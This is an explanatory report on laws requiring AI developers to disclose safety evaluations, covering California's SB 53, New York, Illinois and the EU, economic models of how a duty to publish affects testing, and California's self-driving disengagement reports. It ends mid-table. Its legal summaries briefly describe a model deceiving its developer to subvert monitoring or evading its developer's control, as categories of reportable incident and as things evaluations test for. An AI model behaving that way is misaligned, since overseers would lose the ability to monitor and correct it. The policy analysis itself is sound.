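# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety evaluations: effects on what developers test and how readers interpret the results

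## What AI developers must publish, and who reads it

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They check, for instance, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tries to get around its developer's controls. For several years they published some of the results voluntarily. Since January 1, 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required part of that disclosure. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules, under which developers give most of the detail to a regulator.

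Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to report information, either to the public or only to an authority. Supporters hope that developers will test more carefully if they have to show their testing, and that outsiders will then be able to judge the risk for themselves. However, a developer that must publish bad results has a reason not to look for them, and a reader who sees an alarming number may not know whether the model is dangerous or the testing was unusually thorough. If developers choose which tests to run and report, those choices may also be evidence about risk. The effects of disclosure depend largely on what the laws require and who reads the results.

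### Tests, results, ratings and releases

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards hold. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks would typically give it a set of hacking exercises and report how many it solves, such as 26 out of 40.

The developer interprets the result of 26 out of 40 using its safety framework, the published rules for which risks it tests, what result counts as dangerous and what it then does. The framework sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. Here, that level is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Nobody was defending the networks in the exercises, so the safety team concludes that the model falls short of the threshold and rates its risk "medium".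 Managers then decide to release the model for sale with a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking.

People often confuse these four things. Only the result resembles a measurement. A second team could look at the same 26, reason that the model would have solved more with better tools and more attempts, and rate it "high". A "high" rating wouldn't necessarily stop the release, since frameworks usually require more safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

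The result also depends on whether the filter was on during the test. If the developer ran the exercises before adding its filter, 26 is the result of a pre-mitigation test. The same model might solve three in a post-mitigation test, with the filter on. Both numbers would be true, but the pre-mitigation result measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way past the filter, while the post-mitigation result describes the product that customers get.

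Developers usually report the results of safety evaluations in a system card, a document published with a model that also describes the model itself. Some also write risk reports, which use test results and other evidence to argue how much risk the company's models pose overall. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer, may have run some of the tests or reviewed the evidence.

### California's SB 53

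California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, classifies developers by the computation used to train their models and by their revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer need only publish basic facts with each new model, such as its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it.

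SB 53's safety duties cover only "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish the results of testing whether its chatbot flatters people or gives bad medical advice.

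Within that scope, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, acts on the results, uses outside assessors and manages risk from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

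A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps the company took to meet the framework's requirements. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. System cards from 2026 onward therefore mix required and voluntary material, and developers don't have to mark which is which.

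Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must issue the public report only when they make a model available to third parties, and access given mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for a year without having to tell the public how it tested the model.

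Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, that counts as an incident unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior. The drafters seem to have included this exception to avoid penalizing developers for testing for deception.

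Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt.

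Under SB 53, only large developers are liable for the civil penalty, only the state attorney general can sue for it, and it is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change developers' behavior much. If the law does change it, the causes will probably be the side effects of lawsuits, embarrassment, and the reactions of people who read the documents.

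### Developers still choose the tests

SB 53 does not require developers to run any particular test, reach a passing score, or put a minimum effort into testing, and it doesn't forbid the release of a model that does badly. A developer must summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework, but it writes that framework itself. If it never commits to testing for some ability, it may have no result on that ability to disclose. It can't legally promise a test and then skip it, because breaking its own framework is a violation, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one.

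The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections prescribe no common format or tests, so two developers can both comply with reports that nobody can compare. Developers also have plenty of room for selective reporting, which means publishing some test results and withholding others because of what they show. They would have to avoid breaching the ban on misleading statements, but they can largely choose whether to share results from outside the framework.

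This freedom is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules written too late leave people exposed. It explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules, so the act lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's office released before the act passed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey similarly argues that states are right to begin with compulsory transparency, because detailed rules would soon fall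 behind the technology.

It is less clear that the "verify" half exists yet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that the law provides no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection looks right based on the text of the act. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries written by the developer, and nothing in the act entitles it to see the underlying results or run its own tests. The act does give some whistleblowers protection. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a violation, or a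 specific and substantial catastrophic danger, to the attorney general.

California may tighten these requirements. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards and require independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). As of December 4, none of this was law, and the legislature was not due to return until December 7 (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

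It is also hard to tell what SB 53 has changed. The legislature found that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, judged that much of the act codifies what major companies already claimed to do. So a safety evaluation in a 2026 system card isn't good evidence of the law's effect, because the developer might well have published it anyway. SB 53 did not apply to anything US developers published before January 2026.

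### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The other two state laws follow California's closely. Lawyers at DLA Piper found the three very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audit as the one big exception (*The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Dunne thinks the resemblance is probably intentional (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, adds a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Some of what that office receives will be confidential. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share such reports over a platform that financial regulators already use.

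Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes furthest. Developers above the $500 million revenue line will have to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but it doesn't assess whether the developer promised the right tests. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's recent laws on AI auditors regulate who may do such work but don't require developers to commission any.

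The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives providers a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act.

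A signatory to the Code sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report with its evaluations, their results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. According to a UC Davis blog post, SB 53 requires public disclosure of safety and security protocols, and the AI Act doesn't. But the Code gives developers less choice than SB 53 over which risks to assess. Every signatory has to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in SB 53.

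| Law | What the public sees | What goes to an authority | In force in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results at release | Summaries of risk from internal use and incident reports, both confidential | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports; some confidential safety reports | No, from January 2027 |
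| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; transparency reports for new models | Incident reports | No, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework, a detailed report on each model, incident reports | Yes: duties since August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |

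The United States has no federal equivalent. Tam reports in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the administration largely favors voluntary safeguards and that several bipartisan bills have yet to pass Congress. The American evidence on a legal duty to publish safety evaluations therefore comes from one state and covers less than a year.

### Five audiences

If the system card for the model discussed earlier reports that the model solved 26 of 40 hacking exercises, different readers will want to learn different things from that figure.

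Regulators have to decide whether to act. California's attorney general faces the narrow question of whether the company kept the promises in its framework and whether it misled anyone. A score of 26 is not a violation. The AI Office in Brussels has a fuller report and can ask more broadly whether the company has good grounds for calling the risk acceptable. Lawmakers read the same documents to decide whether the rules are strict enough.

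Investors decide whether to put money into the company and at what price. The score is ambiguous for them because a model that is good at hacking is probably also good at programming, which helps it sell, but it may also bring lawsuits and regulation. Brookings suggests that counterparties may come to expect transparency reports in fundraising, acquisitions and procurement, which would make business customers a similar audience.

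Members of the public decide whether to use the product and, as voters, how much regulation to ask for. Few will ever open a system card. Most will see the figure of 26 only in a headline, if at all, without the framework that defines what it should be compared with.

Watchdog groups and journalists read system cards and decide whether a gap between what a developer promised and what it reported is worth a public accusation, such as the allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53. Because the law has no routine inspections, much of its enforcement starts with these groups and reporters. They have only the public documents and whatever insiders tell them, so a vague framework makes their work much harder.

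Rival developers have to decide how much testing to do and how soon to release their own models. They learn how capable a competitor's model is from the 26, and how much testing the competitor thought was enough from the rest of the card. SB 53 gives the competitor's judgment about testing some legal weight, because each large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry is a handful of companies that read one another's reports.

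## How a duty to publish results can reduce testing

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the safety evaluations they run under their frameworks, but lets them decide which evaluations to promise. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a simpler case in which a firm can pay to find out whether its product is dangerous, and the law either requires it to publish whatever it finds or lets it choose. Several of their papers conclude that firms test less when the law requires publication. These papers compare hypothetical rules, mostly with drugs and consumer goods in mind, and contain no data on AI developers. They can therefore explain how a duty to publish might discourage testing, but not whether SB 53 has done so.

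### Why firms might publish bad news voluntarily

The older theory implies that buyers may not need a disclosure law. Suppose five developers have AI models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a buyer, allowing for their risks. Each developer knows its own model's value, while buyers know the five values but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes anything, buyers will pay the average, 60. The developers with models worth 100 and 80 can get more by publishing their test results, so they do. The remaining models are worth 60, 40 and 20, so buyers lower their offer for each of them to the new average, 40. The developer with the model worth 60 then publishes, the offer drops to 30, and the developer with the model worth 40 publishes too. Only the developer with the worst model stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that the model is worth 20.

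In what economists call unraveling, voluntary disclosure becomes complete because readers take silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this can happen even with a single seller whom buyers have never dealt with. His example is a seller of boxed apples who may be vague about the contents but can't lie. If the label promises "at least six" apples, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may hide any of them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by showing everything.

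Both proofs assume that the seller already knows the quality of the product, that buyers know the seller knows it, that publishing is free and that buyers can check what the seller publishes. In Milgrom's basic version, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can't verify this. When a result is missing, the developer might not have run the test, so a developer with a bad result can withhold it and appear not to have tested.

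This ambiguity is one of two standard explanations for why unraveling stops. The other is that disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that both are special cases of one theory, in which each firm has a disclosure cost that outsiders can't observe. In this theory, a firm with no information to disclose has an infinite cost.

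Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. In one possible outcome, the salesman shows as many as the buyer can absorb, choosing the most favorable. This buyer seems closer to a journalist who has an afternoon to read a long system card.

Grossman was skeptical of broad disclosure laws. He argued that firms afraid of lawsuits would publish so much that buyers could no longer pick out what mattered. But he urged "extreme caution" about his policy conclusion because it assumes that disclosure costs nothing. He also saw an apparent benefit where buyers don't know what to ask, and most people outside the AI industry don't know which tests a developer could have run.

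### The testing paradox

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied a seller that doesn't know the quality of its product and must decide whether to test it. They found, paradoxically, that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

An example with invented numbers shows how a duty to publish could reduce testing. A developer has a new AI model that is safe with probability 0.8. A safe model is worth 100 to buyers and an unsafe one is worth 20, so an untested model is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 on average. A safety evaluation that would reveal whether the model is safe costs 3. Buyers know all these figures, but they can't see whether the developer has run the evaluation.

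Suppose first that the law requires the developer to publish any result it has, and that everyone obeys. If the developer tests, it will sell the model for 100 or 20, depending on the result. The average price is 84, which leaves 81 after the cost of the test. If it doesn't test, it publishes nothing. Buyers know it would have had to publish any result, so they conclude that the model is untested and pay 84. The developer therefore earns 3 more on average by not testing.

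If disclosure is voluntary and buyers still pay 84 for a model whose developer says nothing, the developer can test in secret, publish the result if the model is safe, and otherwise keep quiet. On average it makes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 84 − 3 = 93.8, which beats 84. But buyers can work this out too, and once they expect developers to test, they read silence as a bad result and pay only 20. Testing then earns the developer 81 on average, compared with 20 for not testing, so it tests. It also gains nothing by hiding a bad result, since silence and a bad result both earn 20.

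The developer therefore tests when disclosure is voluntary and doesn't when it is mandatory. It also makes more money under the mandatory rule, 84 instead of 81, because it can skip the test without readers suspecting it of hiding a bad result.

The paradox in the original paper doesn't depend on testing being expensive. Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that sellers could get the information for free, as Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain in the working paper *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. If the test in the example were free, a developer under a duty to publish would get 84 on average whether it tested or not, and the slightest cost or dislike of risk would deter it from testing.

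The missing test may not be a loss, since a drop in testing matters only if somebody would have used the results. Buyers in the example take the model whether it is worth 100 or 20, so the test changes only the price, and the 3 spent on it is wasted. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, similarly distinguished "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise value. He concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

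Somebody can usually use the result of an AI safety evaluation to prevent harm. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, and buyers would pay 100 for a safe model and 20 for an unsafe one. Testing costs 3, and an unsafe model does 100 worth of damage to people who never bought it. Releasing the model untested produces 84 for the buyers and the developer but an average of 20 in damage, for a total of 64. Testing it and releasing it only if it is safe produces 80 − 3 = 77, so testing is better for society. The developer still prefers not to test, because it would earn 84 without the test and 81 with it, and it doesn't pay for the damage. A duty to publish wouldn't solve this even if the developer did test, because buyers would still pay 20 for a model with a published bad result, and SB 53 doesn't forbid the developer from selling it.

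### What reverses the result

The simplest remedy is to require testing as well as publication. If a developer that skips the test can expect a fine of 5, not testing yields 79 and testing yields 81, so it tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how much information firms acquire, but they object that regulators don't know enough to do this well. The published version of *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two US examples. Bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. A list of compulsory AI tests would probably have similar gaps, and it would go out of date faster.

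The result also reverses if the developer can repair an unsafe model and buyers can see that the repair worked. Suppose a repair costs 10. A developer that tests always ends up with a model worth 100, pays 3 for the test, and pays for a repair one time in five. That leaves 100 − 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 95 on average, against 84 for not testing. Testing is more profitable as long as the repair costs less than 65.

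In this example, liability to buyers encourages testing only if the developer can act on what it learns. Suppose the developer must compensate buyers for the 80 they lose if the model is unsafe. Buyers will then pay 100 for any model, and a developer that doesn't test expects to pay out 0.2 × 80 = 16, which leaves it with 84. Testing leaves it with 81, because it expects to pay the same compensation plus the cost of the test. Polinsky and Shavell reach a more favorable conclusion because their firms can adjust their prices once they know what compensation will cost, which makes the information useful to them. They also find that under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, because buyers who will be fully compensated don't care what the tests found.

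Liability to outsiders has a stronger effect. If the developer must pay for the 100 in damage that an unsafe model does to other people, releasing an untested model yields 84 − 20 = 64. Testing the model and shelving it if it is unsafe yields 77, the same as the total for society. But under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model all take the required care in making their products, so they never pay, and their incentive to avoid testing is the same as with no liability. A court that counted a failure to test as negligence would change this, because it would in effect impose a duty to test.

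| Situation | Developer's average return if it tests | If it doesn't test | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary disclosure, buyers pay 84 for silence | 93.8 | 84 | Tests, until buyers catch on |
| Voluntary disclosure, buyers treat silence as a bad result | 81 | 20 | Tests |
| Duty to publish | 81 | 84 | Doesn't test |
| Duty to publish, plus an expected fine of 5 for not testing | 81 | 79 | Tests |
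| Duty to publish, repair possible for 10 | 95 | 84 | Tests |
| Duty to publish, liability for 100 in damage to outsiders | 77 | 64 | Tests, and shelves an unsafe model |

### When some firms test and others don't

The example so far has an all-or-nothing outcome because every developer faces the same cost of testing. Polinsky and Shavell more realistically let the cost vary between firms, which stops voluntary disclosure from unraveling completely.

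Suppose the evaluation costs 3 for half of all developers and 50 for the other half, who lack the expertise. Under voluntary disclosure, the first half test their models and publish only good results. When a developer publishes nothing, buyers can't tell whether it is one of the many that never tested or one of the few that got a bad result. They will pay about 73 for its model, the average worth of all models without published results. A developer with a bad result would get 20 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 73. Polinsky and Shavell write that such firms "ride on the coattails" of those that never tested.

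Selective reporting is therefore a stable outcome here, even though buyers know about it. Buyers overpay for some models, paying 73 for ones worth 20, and underpay for untested models, which sell at the same price but are worth 84 on average. Under a duty to publish, buyers rightly pay 84 for every model, so they make neither mistake. But nobody tests, so the 40% of developers who would have published a good result under the voluntary rule have no result to publish.

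The general argument uses the firm's profit π(*h*), which falls as the harm *h* that buyers expect from the product rises. Under a duty to publish, the value to the firm of learning *h* is

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]),

which is the average profit when everyone knows the harm minus the profit when everyone assumes the average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, let *h*\* be the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. The firm publishes only if its result is better than *h*\*, so the information is worth the average of π(*h*) − π(*h*\*) over results better than *h*\*, with all other results counting as zero. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this second value is always larger. The firm can hide bad results, which makes testing more attractive, and buyers are suspicious of silence, which makes not testing less attractive. A firm tests if its cost is below the value of the information, so more firms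 test under voluntary disclosure.

In their analysis, the duty reduces testing but does not eliminate it. The firms set their own prices, and a firm that knows how harmful its product is can choose a better price, so it gains from testing even if it must publish the results. But its gain is usually smaller than the information's value to society. If the demand curve is a straight line, the firm captures exactly half of that value, so under a duty to publish, some firms skip tests whose value to society exceeds their cost.

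The duty brings bad results into the open and spares untested firms from unfair suspicion, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and therefore more published good results. Which rule is better overall depends on the size of these effects, and Polinsky and Shavell say they couldn't find a simple description of when each is better. For catastrophic risks from AI, the duty seems better, since bad results matter most and voluntary disclosure lets firms hide them. But the duty only helps if developers still run the tests that would produce those results.

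### What happens when enforcement gets stricter

A duty to publish is only as effective as its enforcement. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller under such a duty can escape liability either by disclosing what it knows or by avoiding learning anything. A heavier penalty for concealment makes both options more attractive.

In the example, suppose that buyers pay 84 for a model with no published result and that the authorities catch half of the developers who hide a bad result. A developer that gets caught sells its model for 20 and pays a fine. A developer with a bad result expects 52 minus half the fine if it hides the result and 20 if it publishes, so it will hide the result unless the fine is at least 64. But for a developer that hasn't tested yet, testing stops being worthwhile once the fine exceeds 34. A fine of 40 would therefore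 discourage testing without making developers publish bad results they already have.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017) develop this idea into a full theory in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, with clinical trials in mind. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. After several such scandals, a 2007 US law required companies to post basic trial results, and campaigners have called for stricter enforcement ever since. Dahm, González and Porteiro argue that enforcement has a drawback that policy discussions seem to have missed.

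In one model, a firm decides whether to pay for a test, which may be inconclusive. If the firm publishes nothing, an agency inspects the product and may find any flaw it has. If the agency finds a flaw that the firm knew about, it fines the firm. Compared with no enforcement, any combination of inspections and fines makes some firms report honestly but also reduces the incentive to test. In one numerical example, firms without enforcement test when the initial probability that their product is good is between about 0.21 and 0.88. With a small chance of detection and a large fine, they test only when that probability is between 0.28 and 0.81.

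Besides the fine, inspections themselves can discourage testing. When an inspection finds nothing wrong with a silent firm's product, the public becomes more confident in it, especially if the inspection was thorough. This "confidence effect" benefits firms that haven't tested, so they have less need to test. It can also encourage firms to conceal bad results, because a firm whose bad result escapes a thorough inspection gets a better price than one whose bad result escapes a weak inspection. Under some conditions, the fine therefore has to rise with the quality of inspections to deter concealment.

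Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting, because eliminating it would deter too much testing. The 2018 version of their paper (Dahm, González and Porteiro) adds that whether mandatory disclosure helps depends on how the authorities enforce it. When enforcement is weak, even the theory doesn't give a single answer, because firms may settle into either testing or not testing, depending on what the public expects.

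California's enforcement is weak by these standards, with small fines and no state inspections that could reassure people by finding no problems. On this theory, the law's official penalties should have little effect on concealment or testing. But Dahm and colleagues note that the probability of detection can also include exposure through whistleblowers, lawsuits and investigative journalism, on which SB 53 mostly relies. The damage to a developer's reputation could be much larger than the fine, and if so, the developer would have a stronger incentive not to test for problems.

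### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The firms in these papers test their products mainly to influence buyers. AI developers also test because they need to know what a model can do in order to improve it, choose safeguards and tell customers what it is good for. The repair case in the example is therefore more realistic than the basic one, and it suggests that developers would continue most of their testing under a duty to publish.

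The basic result is also fragile. Under the duty, a good result occurs four times out of five and raises the price by 16, while a bad one occurs one time in five and lowers it by 64. These changes average out to zero, so the developer's only reason not to test is the 3 it would pay for the test. Any engineering benefit worth more than 3 would reverse its decision.

This balance depends on the price rising in a straight line with the public's confidence that the product is safe. Dahm and colleagues explain that a firm then gains nothing on average from information it has to publish. If the market disproportionately rewards an excellent reputation, testing becomes an attractive gamble and the firm will pay for it. They think the drug industry is like this, citing research that found the most successful tenth of new drugs accounted for 52% of the total value.

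I doubt the same is true of safety results for AI models. A good result on a biological weapons test probably wins few extra customers, while a bad one could attract regulators, lawyers and reporters. If publishing a bad result lowers the developer's return by another 30 in the example, the average return from testing falls from 81 to 75. But some results that are bad for safety, such as a high hacking score, may help sales.

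Engineering reasons to test are also weaker for some risks than for others. A developer has a strong reason to find out whether its model deletes customers' files, because customers will leave if it does. But if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who aren't customers, so customers may not value the model any less. For the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, the gap between 100 and 20 could therefore be much smaller for buyers, and they would put little pressure on developers to test under either rule. Developers were already publishing such tests before 2026, which suggests that they had motives these papers leave out, such as pressure from governments and their own staff, or a wish to know the results.

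The papers also assume that a firm with a duty to publish is free not to test. This is only partly true under SB 53, because a large developer can't skip a test it has promised in its framework. For evaluations inside the framework, the law comes close to requiring both testing and publication, so the duty to publish no longer discourages testing. Evaluations outside the framework are closer to the voluntary case. The incentive to avoid learning bad news therefore applies mainly when a developer writes or revises its framework and decides what to promise.

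The act's incident-reporting rule may still make testing for deception risky, since a developer that catches its model deceiving it may have to tell the state. Evaluations designed to elicit deception are exempt, which removes one deterrent to testing, but the developer may have to publish the results anyway as part of its assessment.

It is less clear whether readers will believe that a silent developer has no results to disclose. In the example, buyers pay 84 for an untested model because they trust the law to make the developer disclose any result it has. Polinsky and Shavell justify this trust by noting that a government can compel testimony and issue subpoenas, whereas a private auditor couldn't reliably certify that a firm doesn't know something. California has those powers in principle, but nobody routinely checks for undisclosed results. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*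 (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "enforcement gap" in laws that require developers to disclose their training data, where outsiders can rarely verify a disclosure without seeing the data. Readers who don't trust the law to expose hidden results have reason to be suspicious of silence. If they are suspicious in practice, which experiments would have to show, developers keep some of the incentive to test that they have under the voluntary rule.

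Readers could interpret silence more easily if they knew which tests had taken place. In medicine, companies record clinical trials in registries, so outsiders know a trial exists even if nobody publishes the results. A safety framework works a little like a registry if it is precise enough for readers to know in advance which results to expect. Illinois's compliance audits could help with promised tests, but the auditors will have no particular reason to look for tests that a developer ran outside its framework.

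The assumption that a firm either runs a test or doesn't is probably the one that fits AI worst. Evaluators can give a model better or worse tools, allow it more or fewer attempts, and spend a week or a month of expert effort bringing out its abilities. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news could run a weak evaluation instead of cancelling it, publish the reassuring score and comply with a loosely worded framework. Economists have begun to study which tests sellers choose, and *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide. If SB 53 does discourage testing, the number of evaluations in system cards may not fall at all. Developers would be more likely to make vaguer promises and put less effort into each test.

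## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California required companies to disclose test results for an AI product before SB 53. From 2014 to 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report each year how far the cars drove themselves and how often the self-driving system disengaged, meaning that it shut off or a human took over. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports, journalists used them to rank the companies, and the companies complained about the rankings. Economists predict that a duty to publish can change what firms test, and the eleven annual sets of reports can be used to check this prediction under a real law. The evidence that people misread the figures is much stronger than the evidence that companies changed their testing, which is weaker than critics of the reports suggested.

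### What counted as a disengagement

California's legislature allowed testing of self-driving cars on public roads in 2012, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because the safety driver, who sits behind the wheel during tests, had to take immediate control to keep the car operating safely. For a car without a driver, the definition covered any deactivation needed to protect the occupants, the public or the car.

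Permit holders had to file a disengagement report by January 1 each year, even if they had done no testing. They reported the number of disengagements, where and in what conditions these happened, and the miles driven in autonomous mode. They could leave out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. The California DMV revoked the permits of two companies that sent no report for 2019 (California DMV, 2020).

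The companies chose the roads, weather conditions and software version for their tests, and told their drivers when to intervene. They also largely decided which interventions to count. Templeton (2021), in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, lists several kinds of intervention. A driver may prevent a real collision, or take over as a precaution when the car would have coped. The software may detect a fault and signal the driver to take over. A driver may also take over when the car hesitates at a turn, out of courtesy to the traffic behind. Preventing a collision clearly counts under the definition, and courtesy probably doesn't. A precaution may or may not count, because the company can decide afterwards that safety didn't require it.

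The California DMV has described its disengagement reporting rule in incompatible ways. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* reproduces a passage in which Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, quoted the department's original explanation. The DMV had wanted to ensure that companies were not "reporting each common or routine disengagement". But in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, the department wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Companies probably interpreted the rule both ways too.

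*Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, noted that Google's first report listed 272 failures of the technology and 69 occasions when a driver took over for safety. Fortune (2016) reported that Google replayed the 69 takeovers in its own simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. The same driving could therefore produce a count of 341, 69 or 13, depending on which events are included. Readers could work out all three from what Google disclosed, but they had to trust its simulator for the 13. Consumer Watchdog asked for the video and technical data.

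### The figures for 2019

The DMV received 60 reports for 2019, covering about 2.88 million miles. VentureBeat reviewed each of the main companies' filings, and the rates below are calculated from its figures.

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
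| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.15 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,667 | 39 |

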